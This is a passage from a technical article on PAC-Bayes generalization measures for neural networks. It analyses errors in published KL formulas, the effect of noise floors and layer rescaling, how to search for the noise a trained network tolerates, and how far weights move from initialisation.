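$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_{i=1}^{\omega}\log\frac{\epsilon^2 + (\sigma'^2+1)\|w\|_2^2/\omega}{\epsilon^2+\sigma'^2 w_i^2}.$$

There are also two smaller errors. The noise variance given just below the bound, $\sigma'^2|w_i| + \epsilon^2$, is missing the square on $|w_i|$, and the search algorithm leaves out $\epsilon$.

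*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) restored the missing square in the noise but reprinted both KL expressions, including the mixed one. AskariHemmat and colleagues reprinted both expressions in 2024.

The proof also omits a union bound over $\sigma_P^2$, which it needs because the best $\sigma_P^2$ depends on the trained weights. The 10 in the measures accounts for the search over noise levels $\sigma'$ instead, but that search needs no union bound because $\sigma'$ appears only in the posterior.

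Restricting $\sigma_P^2$ to 20,000 preset values, each 0.1% above the last, fixes the problem and barely loosens the bound. The values span a factor of nearly 500 million, and a union bound over them adds the same 10. Rounding $\sigma_P^2$ to the nearest preset value raises the KL by about $\omega t^2/4$, where $t$ is the rounding error in $\log\sigma_P^2$. For a million weights and $t$ of at most 0.0005, the increase is under 0.1 nats, which matters far less than the mismatch between the two kinds of noise.

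### Why the distance cancels

Set $\epsilon = 0$ in $\mu_{\text{mag-init}}$ as Jiang and colleagues give it. The sum then splits into two parts:

$$\mu_{\text{mag-init}} = \frac\omega4\log\!\left(1+\frac1{\sigma'^2}\right) + \frac\omega4\,U + \log\frac m\delta+10,$$

$$U = \log\!\left(\frac1\omega\sum_i d_i^2\right) - \frac1\omega\sum_i\log d_i^2.$$

$U$ measures how unevenly the weights moved. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the squared movements, so it is zero when every weight moved equally far and positive otherwise. Multiplying every movement by 100 leaves $U$ unchanged. For a given $\sigma'$, the measure therefore doesn't depend on $D$. The posterior noise and the prior's width both grow in proportion to the movement, and the KL depends only on their relative sizes.

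The remaining KL is roughly proportional to the number of weights. Each weight contributes $\tfrac12\log(1+1/\sigma'^2)$ nats, plus its share of the unevenness. The same expression gives the capacity of a noisy channel with signal-to-noise ratio $1/\sigma'^2$. At $\sigma' = 0.1$, this term is 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, per weight. That is far below the 32 bits per weight of the naive union bound, but the KL for a network with a million weights is still several million bits.

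Take $\omega = 1{,}000{,}000$, $\sigma' = 0.1$, $m = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and suppose that all weights moved equally far, so that $U = 0$. Then

$$\mu_{\text{mag-init}} = 250{,}000\times\log 101 + 25.4 \approx 1{,}153{,}800,$$

and the square-root term, $\sqrt{\mu/(m-1)}$, is about 4.8. The bound is vacuous, and no reduction in the distance can help. To bring the square-root term down to 0.1, $\sigma'$ would have to be about 23, which means noise 23 times as large as the quantity it is scaled to.

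Uneven movement loosens the bound further. If the movements follow a normal distribution, $U$ is about 1.27, which adds roughly 317,600 to the measure. That alone makes the square-root term 2.5, so the bound is vacuous at every noise level.

This algebra helps to explain a puzzle in the results of Jiang and colleagues. They report how well each measure ranks networks that differ only in depth, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (perfect). One table gives 0.874 for $\mu_{\text{mag-init}}$ on CIFAR-10. Another, which averages five runs, gives −0.907 under the same name, the same value as for a plain parameter count.

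The negative value seems more consistent with the formula. The deepest networks in the study had about six times as many weights as the shallowest, and deeper networks generally had smaller gaps, so a measure that grows with the number of weights, $\omega$, puts them in the wrong order. The positive value would require the average contribution per weight to fall by more than a factor of six from the shallowest networks to the deepest. The second table also lists almost the same numbers as the first table's $\mu_{\text{mag-init}}$ under a different label. The first table's entry may therefore be some other quantity, perhaps an average over weights instead of a sum.

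### What the consistent formula gives

With noise scaled to $|w_i|$, as in the actual search, distance does not cancel. For $\epsilon=0$, a quarter of the sum is now

$$\frac\omega4\left[\log\!\left(1+\frac{D^2}{\sigma'^2\|w\|_2^2}\right)+U_w\right],$$

where $U_w$ measures how unevenly the weights are sized, in the same way that $U$ measures uneven movement. Distance enters as a fraction of the length of the trained weight vector, $D/\|w\|$. The table keeps the million weights, $\sigma' = 0.1$ and 50,000 examples, and shows the square-root term.

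| $D/\lVert w\rVert$ | Original formula, equal movements | Consistent formula, equally large weights | Consistent formula, normally distributed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 5.42 |
| 0.5 | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.76 |
| 0.1 | 4.80 | 1.86 | 3.13 |
| 0.01 | 4.80 | 0.22 | 2.53 |

In the third column, a network that moved by 1% of its length would have a useful bound under a magnitude-aware measure. But real weights vary in size, and in the last column the term stays above 2.5 however little the network moves. Even an untrained network would have a KL of 635,000 nats, because a prior with one variance for all weights cannot match a posterior whose variances differ from weight to weight.

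A better prior could avoid this penalty. The starting weights do not depend on the data, so the prior can give each weight its own variance, $\sigma'^2w_{0,i}^2+\epsilon^2$. The prior and posterior are then identical before training, and the KL divergence between them is zero.

This prior also has a weakness, because some weights start near zero and then move. A weight that goes from 0.0005 to 0.0105 adds about 50 nats at $\sigma' = 0.1$, so twenty such weights would reach the 985-nat limit for certifying a 10% error with 50,000 examples.

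### Measured values

AskariHemmat and colleagues computed both kinds of measure on trained networks, which makes it possible to see whether magnitude-aware noise tightens the bound in practice. They report $\sqrt{\mu/m}$, practically the same as the square-root term above. Four of their full-precision networks on CIFAR-10 gave these values:

| Network | $\mu_{\text{init}}$ | $\mu_{\text{mag-init}}$ |
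|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network, narrower | 2.26 | 7.64 |
| Network-in-Network, wider | 1.47 | 7.97 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.19 | 3.66 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.80 | 5.30 |

Magnitude-aware noise made the term about three times as large in three of the networks and more than five times as large in the fourth. It also increased the term in the four full-precision networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, though by smaller factors in most cases. The magnitude-aware formula adds an amount for every weight, and the total added is larger than any reduction from scaling the noise to each weight.

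The mismatch in the formula is unlikely to be the main cause here. The reported values imply that $D$ was only about 5% larger than $\|w\|$ in the ResNet-18 network, so the original and consistent formulas differ mainly through $U$ and $U_w$.

The choice of measure also affects the conclusion about quantisation. As ResNet-18 went from full precision to eight bits and then four, $\mu_{\text{mag-init}}$ fell from 3.66 to 3.36 to 3.29, while the equal-noise measure fell from 1.19 to 0.89 and then rose to 1.79. AskariHemmat and colleagues rely on the magnitude-aware values to conclude that quantised networks lie in flatter regions. That may be right, but $\mu_{\text{mag-init}}$ depends on both $\sigma'$ and how unevenly the weights moved, so a 10% fall is weak evidence about flatness. $\sigma'$ alone would be easier to interpret.

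### The floor brings distance back

Some floor is unavoidable in the original formula. A weight that did not move has $d_i = 0$, and without $\epsilon$ its term would be infinite. With the floor, no weight's logarithm can exceed

$$\log\!\left(1+\frac{(\sigma'^2+1)\,D^2}{\omega\,\epsilon^2}\right).$$

In large networks, the floor affects typical weights as well as these exceptions. Suppose $\omega = 10{,}000{,}000$ and $D = 10$. A typical weight has moved by $10/\sqrt{10{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0032$, so at $\sigma' = 0.1$ the scaled part of its noise is 0.00032. The floor of 0.001 is about three times as large, so most of the noise comes from the floor, which is the same for every weight.

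If all weights moved equally far, each logarithm falls from $\log 101 \approx 4.62$ without the floor to about 2.31 with it. This halves the measure and lowers the square-root term from 15.2 to 10.8, again with 50,000 training examples. The effect depends on distance:

| $D$ | Typical movement per weight | Term with $\epsilon=0$ | Term with $\epsilon=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 15.2 | 2.2 |
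| 10 | 0.0032 | 15.2 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 15.2 | 15.0 |

So the original measure depends on $D$ in large networks only because of the small constant $\epsilon = 0.001$. When the weights move much less than $\epsilon$, the KL is close to $D^2/(2\epsilon^2)$, the equal-noise KL with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.001, but when they move much more, the distance cancels out of the KL.

The floor has less effect in smaller networks that moved equally far, because their typical movement per weight is larger. A comparison across widths can therefore mix networks where the floor matters with networks where it has little effect. $\epsilon$ is also an absolute size, so it affects a network with small weights differently from one with large weights. Any property that relies on the noise being purely relative holds only approximately when the floor is present.

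### Rescaling the layers

If we multiply one layer's weights by $c > 0$ and divide the next layer's by $c$, a ReLU network without biases still computes the same function, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. A good measure should therefore stay the same, but the equal-noise measures change.

With $\epsilon = 0$, relative noise passes this test exactly. A noisy weight in the first layer is $c\,w_i(1+\sigma'\xi_i)$, where $\xi_i$ is a standard Gaussian, and one in the second is $(w_j/c)(1+\sigma'\xi_j)$. The factors $c$ and $1/c$ cancel just as they did without noise. Every noisy copy of the rescaled network therefore computes the same function as a noisy copy of the original, so rescaling does not change $\sigma'$. The same argument works for $\alpha'$.

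This no longer holds for extreme rescalings because of the floor on the noise. Dividing a layer's weights by 100 turns a weight of 0.04 into 0.0004, and noise of 0.001 is then 2.5 times as large as the weight.

The two measures built from the KL do not pass, even without the floor, because all layers share one prior variance. For a million weights of equal magnitude split evenly between two layers, with $\sigma' = 0.1$ and 50,000 examples, the square-root term in the consistent origin-referenced formula is 4.80. Multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the geometric mean of the squared weights unchanged but raises their arithmetic mean by a factor of 50. This adds $\log 50 \approx 3.9$ to each logarithm, on average, and raises the term to 6.53.

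Equal noise on every weight does much worse, because the same rescaling multiplies $\|w\|$ by about 7 and can reduce the tolerated noise $\sigma$ to a tenth, so $\|w\|/\sigma$ can grow about 70-fold.

Giving each layer its own prior variance fixes the origin-referenced measure, because each layer's scale then cancels within that layer and rescaling leaves the total KL unchanged. However, each variance requires a union bound. At 10 nats per layer, this would add 500 nats for a 50-layer network, which is trivial next to the hundreds of thousands of nats in the examples above but is half the total allowed for a 10% certificate.

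This repair does not work for the init-referenced measure, because $w_0$ stays fixed when the layers are rescaled. Suppose each layer moved by a tenth of its own length, so that $D/\|w\| = 0.1$ in every layer, and each layer has its own prior variance. With a million equally large weights, the square-root term is 1.86, as in the earlier table. Multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the function and $\sigma'$ unchanged. But the first layer is now about 0.9 times its new length from its starting weights, and the second is about 9 times its new length from its own, so the term rises to about 5.8.

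Rescaling $w_0$ along with $w$ would restore the old value, but the scaling factors would have to come from the trained network. This would again make the prior depend on the data unless a union bound covers the factors.

Rescaling is partly an artificial problem, since ordinary training does not arbitrarily multiply a layer's weights by 10. It matters more in practice for networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers and can make the size of the preceding weights irrelevant to the output. Zhang and Louis, for example, describe a learning-rate schedule that inflates the weights without changing the function at any step.

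Dziugaite and colleagues, following Jiang and colleagues, merged each batch-normalisation layer into the preceding convolution before computing their measures. The normalisation divides out the scale of that convolution's weights, so the scale is arbitrary, and merging removes it. Even after merging, scale can still be moved between successive layers without changing the network's function.

### Measures that ignore scale by design

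Zhang and Louis recommend that new measures be explicitly invariant to layerwise rescaling and avoid raw parameter magnitudes unless there is a stated reason to use them. They say that normalised versions of sharpness, such as those of Tsuzuku and colleagues (2020) and Kim and colleagues (2022), address the dependence on parameterisation and track test error more reliably than raw sharpness. But they report that normalised measures can still reverse their trends after mild changes to training that leave the predictions stable, so invariance to scale does not remove all irrelevant variation.

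The general KL formula shows what a scale-invariant PAC-Bayes measure has to do. Relative noise for every single weight is more than layer rescaling requires. It is enough to set the noise in layer $l$ to $\sigma'$ times that layer's typical weight, its root-mean-square size, and to use equal noise within the layer. With a separate prior variance for each layer, centred at $w_0$, the KL becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_{l}\frac{\omega_l}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{D_l^2}{\sigma'^2\|w_l\|_2^2}\right),$$

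where $\omega_l$, $D_l$ and $\|w_l\|$ are the number of weights, the distance moved and the final length in layer $l$. If the prior is centred at zero instead, $D_l$ becomes $\|w_l\|$ and the measure is invariant to layer rescaling.

This choice removes the penalty for unevenly sized weights. It also fits how noise acts inside a layer. A unit sums its inputs multiplied by their weights, so noise in a weight disturbs the unit in proportion to the input on that connection, whatever the weight's size. There is therefore no general reason to expect a large weight to tolerate more noise than a small one in the same layer. The case for scaling noise to weight size is strongest between layers, where the overall scale is arbitrary.

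However, ReLU networks allow finer rescalings than this. Multiplying one hidden unit's incoming weights by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ also preserves the function. Noise scaled to each weight is invariant to this rescaling, while a single noise level per layer is not, and this is the main argument for keeping per-weight noise. To make the KL invariant as well, the prior would need scale factors for individual units. With 5,000 hidden units and 10 nats for each, the union bound alone would add 50,000 nats, half the 100,000 that make a bound vacuous with 50,000 examples. A coarser grid would add fewer nats per unit but fit the variances less well.

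## Measuring how much noise a trained network tolerates

None of the formulas above gives the tolerated noise $\sigma$. It depends on how a particular trained network reacts to noise, so experimenters find it by trial. They add noise of some size to the weights, count how many training images the network now gets wrong, and adjust the size. Jiang and colleagues published pseudocode for this search, and later studies use it or close variants. The whole procedure has five steps:

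1. Save $w_0$ before the first training step.
2. Train until the cross-entropy on the training set falls to a fixed value, such as 0.01.
3. Fold each batch-normalisation layer into the convolution before it.
4. Compute $D$ from the folded weights.
5. Search for $\sigma$.

### Folding batch normalisation

A batch-normalisation layer subtracts a running mean $a$ from each channel, divides by a running standard deviation $s$, multiplies by a learned gain $g$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. After training these are all constants, so the preceding convolution can absorb them. Its weights $w$ and bias $b$ become

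$$\tilde w = \frac{g}{s}\,w, \qquad \tilde b = \beta + \frac{g}{s}\,(b-a),$$

and the network computes the same function as before.

Folding can change $D$ a lot. It hardly changes the starting weights, because software usually initialises the layer with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a gain of 1, but it can change the trained weights much more. Suppose a weight starts at 0.03 and ends at 0.04, with $g = 1.2$ and $s = 0.3$ after training. Folding changes the final value to $1.2 \times 0.04 / 0.3 = 0.16$, so the weight has moved by 0.13 instead of 0.01. One could also fold $w_0$ using a mean and variance measured on the training images, but the centre of the prior would then depend on the data.

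This method doesn't fully apply to Transformers because their layer normalisation computes a new mean and variance for every input, so it can't be folded into a fixed set of weights.

### The bisection search

The search starts with an interval that should contain $\sigma$ and tries its midpoint. It draws several copies of the network at that noise level, estimates each copy's accuracy on random minibatches of training images, and averages the results. If the accuracy has fallen by more than the target of 0.1, the search continues in the lower half of the interval. Otherwise it continues in the upper half.

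The numbers below are invented. The network makes no training errors without noise, and the search starts with the interval from 0 to 0.16.

| Step | Interval | $\sigma$ tried | Average training error | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.16 | 0.08 | 62% | 0 to 0.08 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.08 | 0.04 | 21% | 0 to 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.1% | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.03 | 8.4% | 0.03 to 0.04 |
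| 5 | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.035 | 13.5% | 0.03 to 0.035 |

With $D = 20$ and 50,000 training examples, the square-root term of the bound is 1.49 at $\sigma = 0.03$ and 1.28 at $\sigma = 0.035$. Halving the interval five more times would determine $\sigma$ to within about 0.5%. The lower end of the final interval is the safe choice because the noisy copies met the target there.

The pseudocode has an error that anyone reimplementing it should correct. It stops when the drop in accuracy is below a small tolerance, but it should stop when the drop is within that tolerance of the target. With a tolerance of 0.03, the printed rule would stop at step 3 and return 0.02, although the network tolerates 50% more noise than that.

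Bisection assumes that the loss rises steadily with the noise. Jiang and colleagues call this assumption mild and report that it held for almost all their models. It is most plausible for a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, because noise can then improve the fit very little. An undertrained network may improve under some noise, and its error may cross the threshold more than once. Bisection then finds one crossing, not necessarily the one with the largest $\sigma$. The resulting certificate may be looser but is still valid, because the theorem holds for every $\sigma$ on the preset list.

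### What a real search returned

AskariHemmat and colleagues allowed up to 15 halvings, with 10 noisy copies at each. Their published weight lengths and origin-referenced measures are enough to work out $\sigma$ for their full-precision CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | $\lVert w\rVert$ | $\sqrt{\mu_{\text{orig}}/m}$ | Implied $\sigma$ | Nearest simple fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network, narrower | 130.7 | 2.200 | 0.133 | 17/128 |
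| Network-in-Network, wider | 73.0 | 1.328 | 0.123 | 63/512 |
| ResNet-18 | 59.5 | 1.135 | 0.117 | 15/128 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.9 | 1.647 | 0.133 | 17/128 |

The implied values match the fractions to within 0.1%. Repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 2 would produce these fractions as midpoints after eight to ten steps, so the searches probably stopped early, once the accuracy was close enough to the target. The four values of $\sigma$ differ by only 13%, while the weight lengths $\|w\|$ differ by a factor of 2.2, so differences in the measure among these networks come mostly from $\|w\|$.

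### Relative noise and worst-case noise

Finding the relative tolerated noise $\sigma'$ takes one change: each random number is multiplied by the size of its weight before it is added.

The worst-case noise level $\alpha$ is harder to find. It is the largest value for which no change of up to $\alpha$ in each weight raises the training error above 10%, and nobody can check every such change. Jiang and colleagues start from a small random displacement and use gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest. They use cross-entropy as the loss because the error rate has no useful gradient. The algorithm moves the weights back whenever they get too far from their trained values, and it keeps the lowest accuracy from several attempts. For $\alpha'$, the limit on the change in each weight is proportional to that weight's size.

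Gradient ascent can miss the most damaging change, and so overestimate $\alpha$ and make the network look flatter than it is. This seems to have happened to AskariHemmat and colleagues. The equal-noise worst-case measure replaces $1/\sigma^2$ with $\log(2\omega)/\alpha^2$, and their published value for the narrower Network-in-Network model implies that $\alpha$ is about 2. This $\alpha$ and the $\sigma$ of 0.133 that the same network tolerates cannot both be right, because changes of up to 2 include uniform random noise with a standard deviation of 1.15, almost nine times $\sigma$.

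The likely cause is too little ascent. The ascent took 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, which moves the weights by only about 0.002 times the length of the gradient, and gradients are small in a converged network. The search would then have found no damage at any noise level and ended at the top of its interval. Comparing $\alpha$ with $\sigma$ catches this error, because $\alpha$ should never be several times larger.

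### Choosing the threshold

A 10% limit on training error makes sense only if the network starts well below it. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) studied machine-translation Transformers, which do not come close to fitting their training data, so they defined $\sigma$ by a rise of 0.5 in the training loss. If that loss is the usual cross-entropy, a rise of 0.5 multiplies the typical probability of the correct word by about 0.61. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the theorem for error rates gives no guarantee for this $\sigma$.

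| Study | End of training | Limit on the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | cross-entropy of 0.01 | 10% training error |
| Dziugaite and colleagues | cross-entropy of 0.01 and accuracy above 99% | 10% training error |
| AskariHemmat and colleagues | fixed number of epochs | 10% training error, as printed |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 epochs | training loss up by 0.5 |

In the third row, the full-precision ResNet-18 of AskariHemmat and colleagues misclassified 30% of its ImageNet training images even without noise, so no $\sigma$ satisfies the printed definition. The pseudocode still returns a $\sigma$ because it measures the drop from the network's own accuracy. At that $\sigma$, the noisy copies would have an error near 40%, so a certificate would have to start from 0.4 instead of 0.1. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) avoids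 this ambiguity by defining $\sigma$ through the change in error.

The threshold can also change which of two networks tolerates more noise. Suppose noise of 0.02 gives network A an error of 4% and network B an error of 8%, while noise of 0.03 gives A 30% and B 15%. A tolerates more noise at a threshold of 5%, but B tolerates more at 15%.

A 10% threshold also doesn't give the smallest bound. In the invented search above, the bound falls from 1.57 at $\sigma = 0.03$ to 1.33 at 0.04 and 1.18 at 0.08, even though the noisy copies at 0.08 get most training images wrong. Jiang and colleagues fixed the threshold to compare networks at the same drop in training accuracy. They note that optimising the noise directly might give better bounds, but it would have taken too much computation for thousands of networks.

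### When to stop training

Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a fixed cross-entropy of 0.01 because a fixed number of epochs would let faster-learning networks fit the data more closely. The training loss alone could then predict much of the difference in generalisation. They also left out data augmentation, since networks trained with it often failed to reach 0.01. This kind of stopping rule excludes some networks. Dziugaite and colleagues, for example, discarded 300 of 10,000 runs because they missed their targets.

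AskariHemmat and colleagues object that this rule is unfair to quantised networks, which have less capacity, and that stopping early may keep a network from reaching a flatter region. They trained their Network-in-Network models for 300 epochs and kept the version with the lowest training loss. But this left the networks with different training errors, averaging 2.4% at full precision and 6.6% at two bits on CIFAR-10. Under a strict 10% limit on training error, noise could add 7.6 points of error to the full-precision networks and only 3.4 to the two-bit networks.

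The optimiser also matters if training continues after interpolation. Zhang and Louis tracked $\mu_{\text{init}}$ and $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ for a ResNet-50 trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. After the network had fitted every training image, both measures kept rising slowly with Adam but stayed flat with momentum SGD. A comparison at a fixed epoch would therefore partly reflect how long each network had trained past interpolation.

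### How many noisy copies, and at what cost

Testing a larger number of noisy copies gives a more precise estimate of $\sigma$. If error varies between copies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the average over ten copies has a standard error of about 1 point. In the invented example, error near the threshold rises by about 1 point for each 0.001 increase in $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ is uncertain by about 3%. This is precise enough to distinguish networks whose measures differ by a factor of two, but not ones that differ by 2%. Testing each copy on more images does not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the random noise draws.

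Fifteen halvings with ten copies each take up to 150 passes over the training set. For ImageNet, AskariHemmat and colleagues report almost 600 passes in the worst case for all their measures, about what four such searches would need. The measurements took about 33 hours on one A100 GPU for each quantisation level. Training one of their ImageNet models took about 18 hours on eight such GPUs, so measuring a network used roughly a quarter as much GPU time as training it. Using random minibatches makes the search much faster but adds some sampling error.

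Several of these studies have public code, including those of Dziugaite and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Zhang and Louis. The 10% threshold is still used, for example in *Rényi Sharpness*.

### Estimating σ from curvature

Curvature offers a shortcut for large models. For small noise $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, expand the training loss around the trained weights. The first-order term averages to zero because the noise does, which leaves

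$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(w+u)\big] - \text{loss}(w) \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[u^\top H u\big] = \tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of its diagonal entries. If the loss may rise by $\Delta$, then $\sigma \approx \sqrt{2\Delta/\mathrm{tr}(H)}$. A trace of 1,000 and an allowed rise of 0.5, for example, give $\sigma \approx 0.032$. Nobody has to build the full matrix. Averaging $z^\top H z$ over random vectors $z$ of $+1$s and $-1$s estimates the trace, and each product $Hz$ costs only a few times as much as a gradient.

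*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) computes curvature measures that need little compute alongside the PAC-Bayes ones. One is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, estimated on a single batch, which gives the curvature in the direction where perturbing the weights raises the loss most. Another is the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix, built from squared gradients. The study squares one gradient per batch, so larger batches give smaller values, because the gradients of different examples largely cancel near a minimum. For language models, *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound in which the Hessian trace is the flatness factor.

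These estimates can differ greatly from the results of a direct search. The expansion holds only for small noise, while the search increases the noise until it causes errors. Cross-entropy also flattens as a network becomes more confident. If training scales up all the output scores of a network that already fits its data by the same factor, the Hessian can shrink towards zero and the estimated $\sigma$ can grow, although the same noise still causes the same errors. Checking a few networks with a direct search would show whether the estimates are reliable enough for a given comparison.

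### From a measured value to a valid certificate

Dziugaite and colleagues point out that many published measures leave out constants or lower-order terms of the bounds they come from. A certificate must include these terms and the training error of the noisy copies.

That training error is itself an estimate. With ten noisy copies, Hoeffding's inequality at 99% confidence allows the true average to be up to 0.48 higher than the measured one, which is too large a margin for a useful bound. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 23,000 independent draws of noise. This requires less computation than it sounds, because each draw needs only one randomly chosen training image. The draws must be new ones, made after the search has settled on $\sigma$, since the search tends to select noise levels whose measured error was low by chance. If the PAC-Bayes bound and this estimate each fail with probability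 at most 0.01, the certificate holds with probability at least 0.98.

The union bound over $\sigma$ must count every value the search could have returned. A bisection with $k$ halvings can return only $2^k - 1$ different values, if the experimenter fixed the starting interval in advance. Fourteen halvings give 16,383 values, within the limit of 20,000 that Jiang and colleagues allow for. Fifteen give 32,767, which raises the union bound's term from 9.9 nats to 10.4, but their formula is loose enough to cover the increase. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Training for Collaborative Flat Optima Recovery in Deep Learning* (2025) instead uses a geometric grid, in which each value exceeds the last by a fixed percentage.

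Even then, the guarantee covers only the noisy copies, not the trained network. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) extends it to the trained network by assuming that noise changes the average loss by at most a constant times $\sigma^2$. More noise then has a second drawback, because it increases the correction for removing the noise.

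## How far weights move, and what changes the distance

$D$ is much easier to measure than $\sigma$, but it is hard to interpret because it depends on the network's width, the training data and how training was run.

### Wider networks move no further

Nagarajan and Kolter found that $D$ mostly stays flat or falls as width increases, under several training recipes. With cross-entropy, they stopped training once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, so narrow and wide networks fitted the data about equally firmly. They also trained with squared error, using learning rates from 0.01 to 1.

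Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured each layer's distance from initialisation separately. They trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), repeatedly doubling the number of hidden units $H$ from 8 to 32,768. They used no weight decay and stopped training when the cross-entropy reached 0.01 or after 1,000 epochs.

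On CIFAR-10, as the width $H$ increased, the length of the hidden layer's weight vector eventually grew, but its distance from initialisation fell. The distance moved by the weights coming into a single hidden unit shrank faster than $1/\sqrt H$. These weights ended almost at right angles to their starting values in small networks, but still pointed in almost the same direction in large ones. The output layer's length and its distance from initialisation were nearly equal, so its starting values mattered little.

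### The wide-network limit

A short calculation shows why $D$ can stay bounded as a network grows. Take one hidden layer of $H$ ReLU units with outgoing weights of size about $1/\sqrt H$, a common choice at initialisation. Suppose that training has to raise the output by 1 on an input of length 1, and that every unit is active on that input. If each unit's incoming weights move by $\beta$ in the helpful direction, each unit contributes $\beta/\sqrt H$ and all of them together contribute $\beta\sqrt H$. The required movement per unit is therefore $\beta = 1/\sqrt H$, and the total distance is

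$$D = \sqrt{H\beta^2} = 1$$

at every width. With 100 units, each moves by 0.1, and with 10,000 units, each moves by 0.01. If each unit's incoming weights start with length 1, the hidden layer's starting length is $\sqrt H$, so the layer turns by about 5.7 degrees in the first case and 0.57 degrees in the second.

Because each unit hardly changes, a very wide network behaves almost linearly in its weights. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, taken at $w_0$. Then

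$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + g(x)\cdot(w - w_0).$$

Gradient descent on squared error moves the weights only along the gradients of the training examples, so in this approximation it finds the exact fit closest to $w_0$. The distance to that fit is given by

$$D^2 = r^\top K^{-1} r, \qquad K_{ij} = g(x_i)\cdot g(x_j),$$

where $r$ lists the differences between the labels and the untrained network's outputs. $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, evaluated on the training set. It approaches a fixed matrix as the width grows, and $D$ approaches a fixed value with it.

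This result depends on the scale of the starting weights. If the outgoing weights start at about $1/H$, the same calculation gives $\beta = 1$ and $D = \sqrt H$. A width-independent $D$ is therefore partly a consequence of the usual initialisation, which makes it weaker evidence about the complexity of what the network learned.

Neyshabur and colleagues give an intuitive explanation of the same limit. A huge random hidden layer already contains almost any feature the task needs, so training mostly selects among them through the output layer. A narrow network starts with fewer features, so training must change its hidden units more. This would explain why the measured $D$ in the hidden layer fell with width, whereas the calculation above predicts only that it stays constant.

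### More training examples and wrong labels

$D$ grows with the training set size $m$. In their width experiments, Nagarajan and Kolter found that $D$ grew at a rate between $m^{0.25}$ and $m^{0.4}$ for correctly labelled data, so ten times as many examples increased $D$ by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5. The growth was steeper in narrower networks.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured this growth in fully connected MNIST networks of width 1,024. They trained the networks with a learning rate of 0.1 and one image per update, until 99% of the images had a margin of at least 10. $D$ grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$, which works against the division by $m$ in the bound, while the test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$. The first layer's movement depended most on $m$.

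With squared error, which a network can minimise at a finite distance, $D$ still grew as about $m^{0.35}$. The growth therefore doesn't depend on using cross-entropy, which can push weights outwards without limit. The distance from zero also grew, as about $m^{0.42}$ in a network of width 256 once there were more than 8,192 examples.

The wide-network formula helps explain both this growth and the effect of wrong labels. Suppose two images have gradients of length 1 with an inner product of 0.9, so a small step along one image's gradient changes the other's output by 90% as much, and that the untrained network outputs zero for both. Fitting one image with label 1 takes $D = 1$. Fitting both with label 1 takes $D = 1.03$, because nearly the same movement serves for both. If the second label is $-1$, the two outputs have to move in opposite directions despite their similar gradients, and $D$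 rises to 4.47.

More data cannot decrease $D$ in this model, because a fit to the larger set also fits the smaller one. How fast $D$ grows depends on how much the new examples have in common with the old ones. If all gradients were orthogonal, each example would add 1 to $D^2$ and $D$ would grow as $m^{0.5}$, while near-duplicates with the same label would add almost nothing. The measured exponents of 0.25 to 0.4 lie between these cases. Random labels of $\pm 1$ prevent similar images from sharing weight changes, and the average $D^2$ is then at least $m$.

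The experiments agree with this qualitatively. When Nagarajan and Kolter corrupted the labels, $D$ rose with the share of wrong labels, and it rose more in larger training sets. Some of these runs used two MNIST classes with part of the labels randomised, and others used entirely random labels. Nagarajan (2021) concludes in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* that stronger memorisation takes more movement, which makes $D$ an informative measure of complexity. The measurements probably understate the effect, because the squared-error runs with noisy labels stopped at about 10% of the initial loss, before the networks had fully memorised the wrong labels.

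### Training time, learning rate and batch size

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, tracked the distance from initialisation, $D$, during the first phase of training, before the learning rate drops. Their main network was a ResNet-44 image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum. $D$ grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, $t$, and reached about 10. With logarithmic growth, going from 1,000 to 100,000 updates multiplies $D$ by only 1.7. In an ordinary random walk, distance grows as $\sqrt t$, so the same increase in updates would multiply it by 10.

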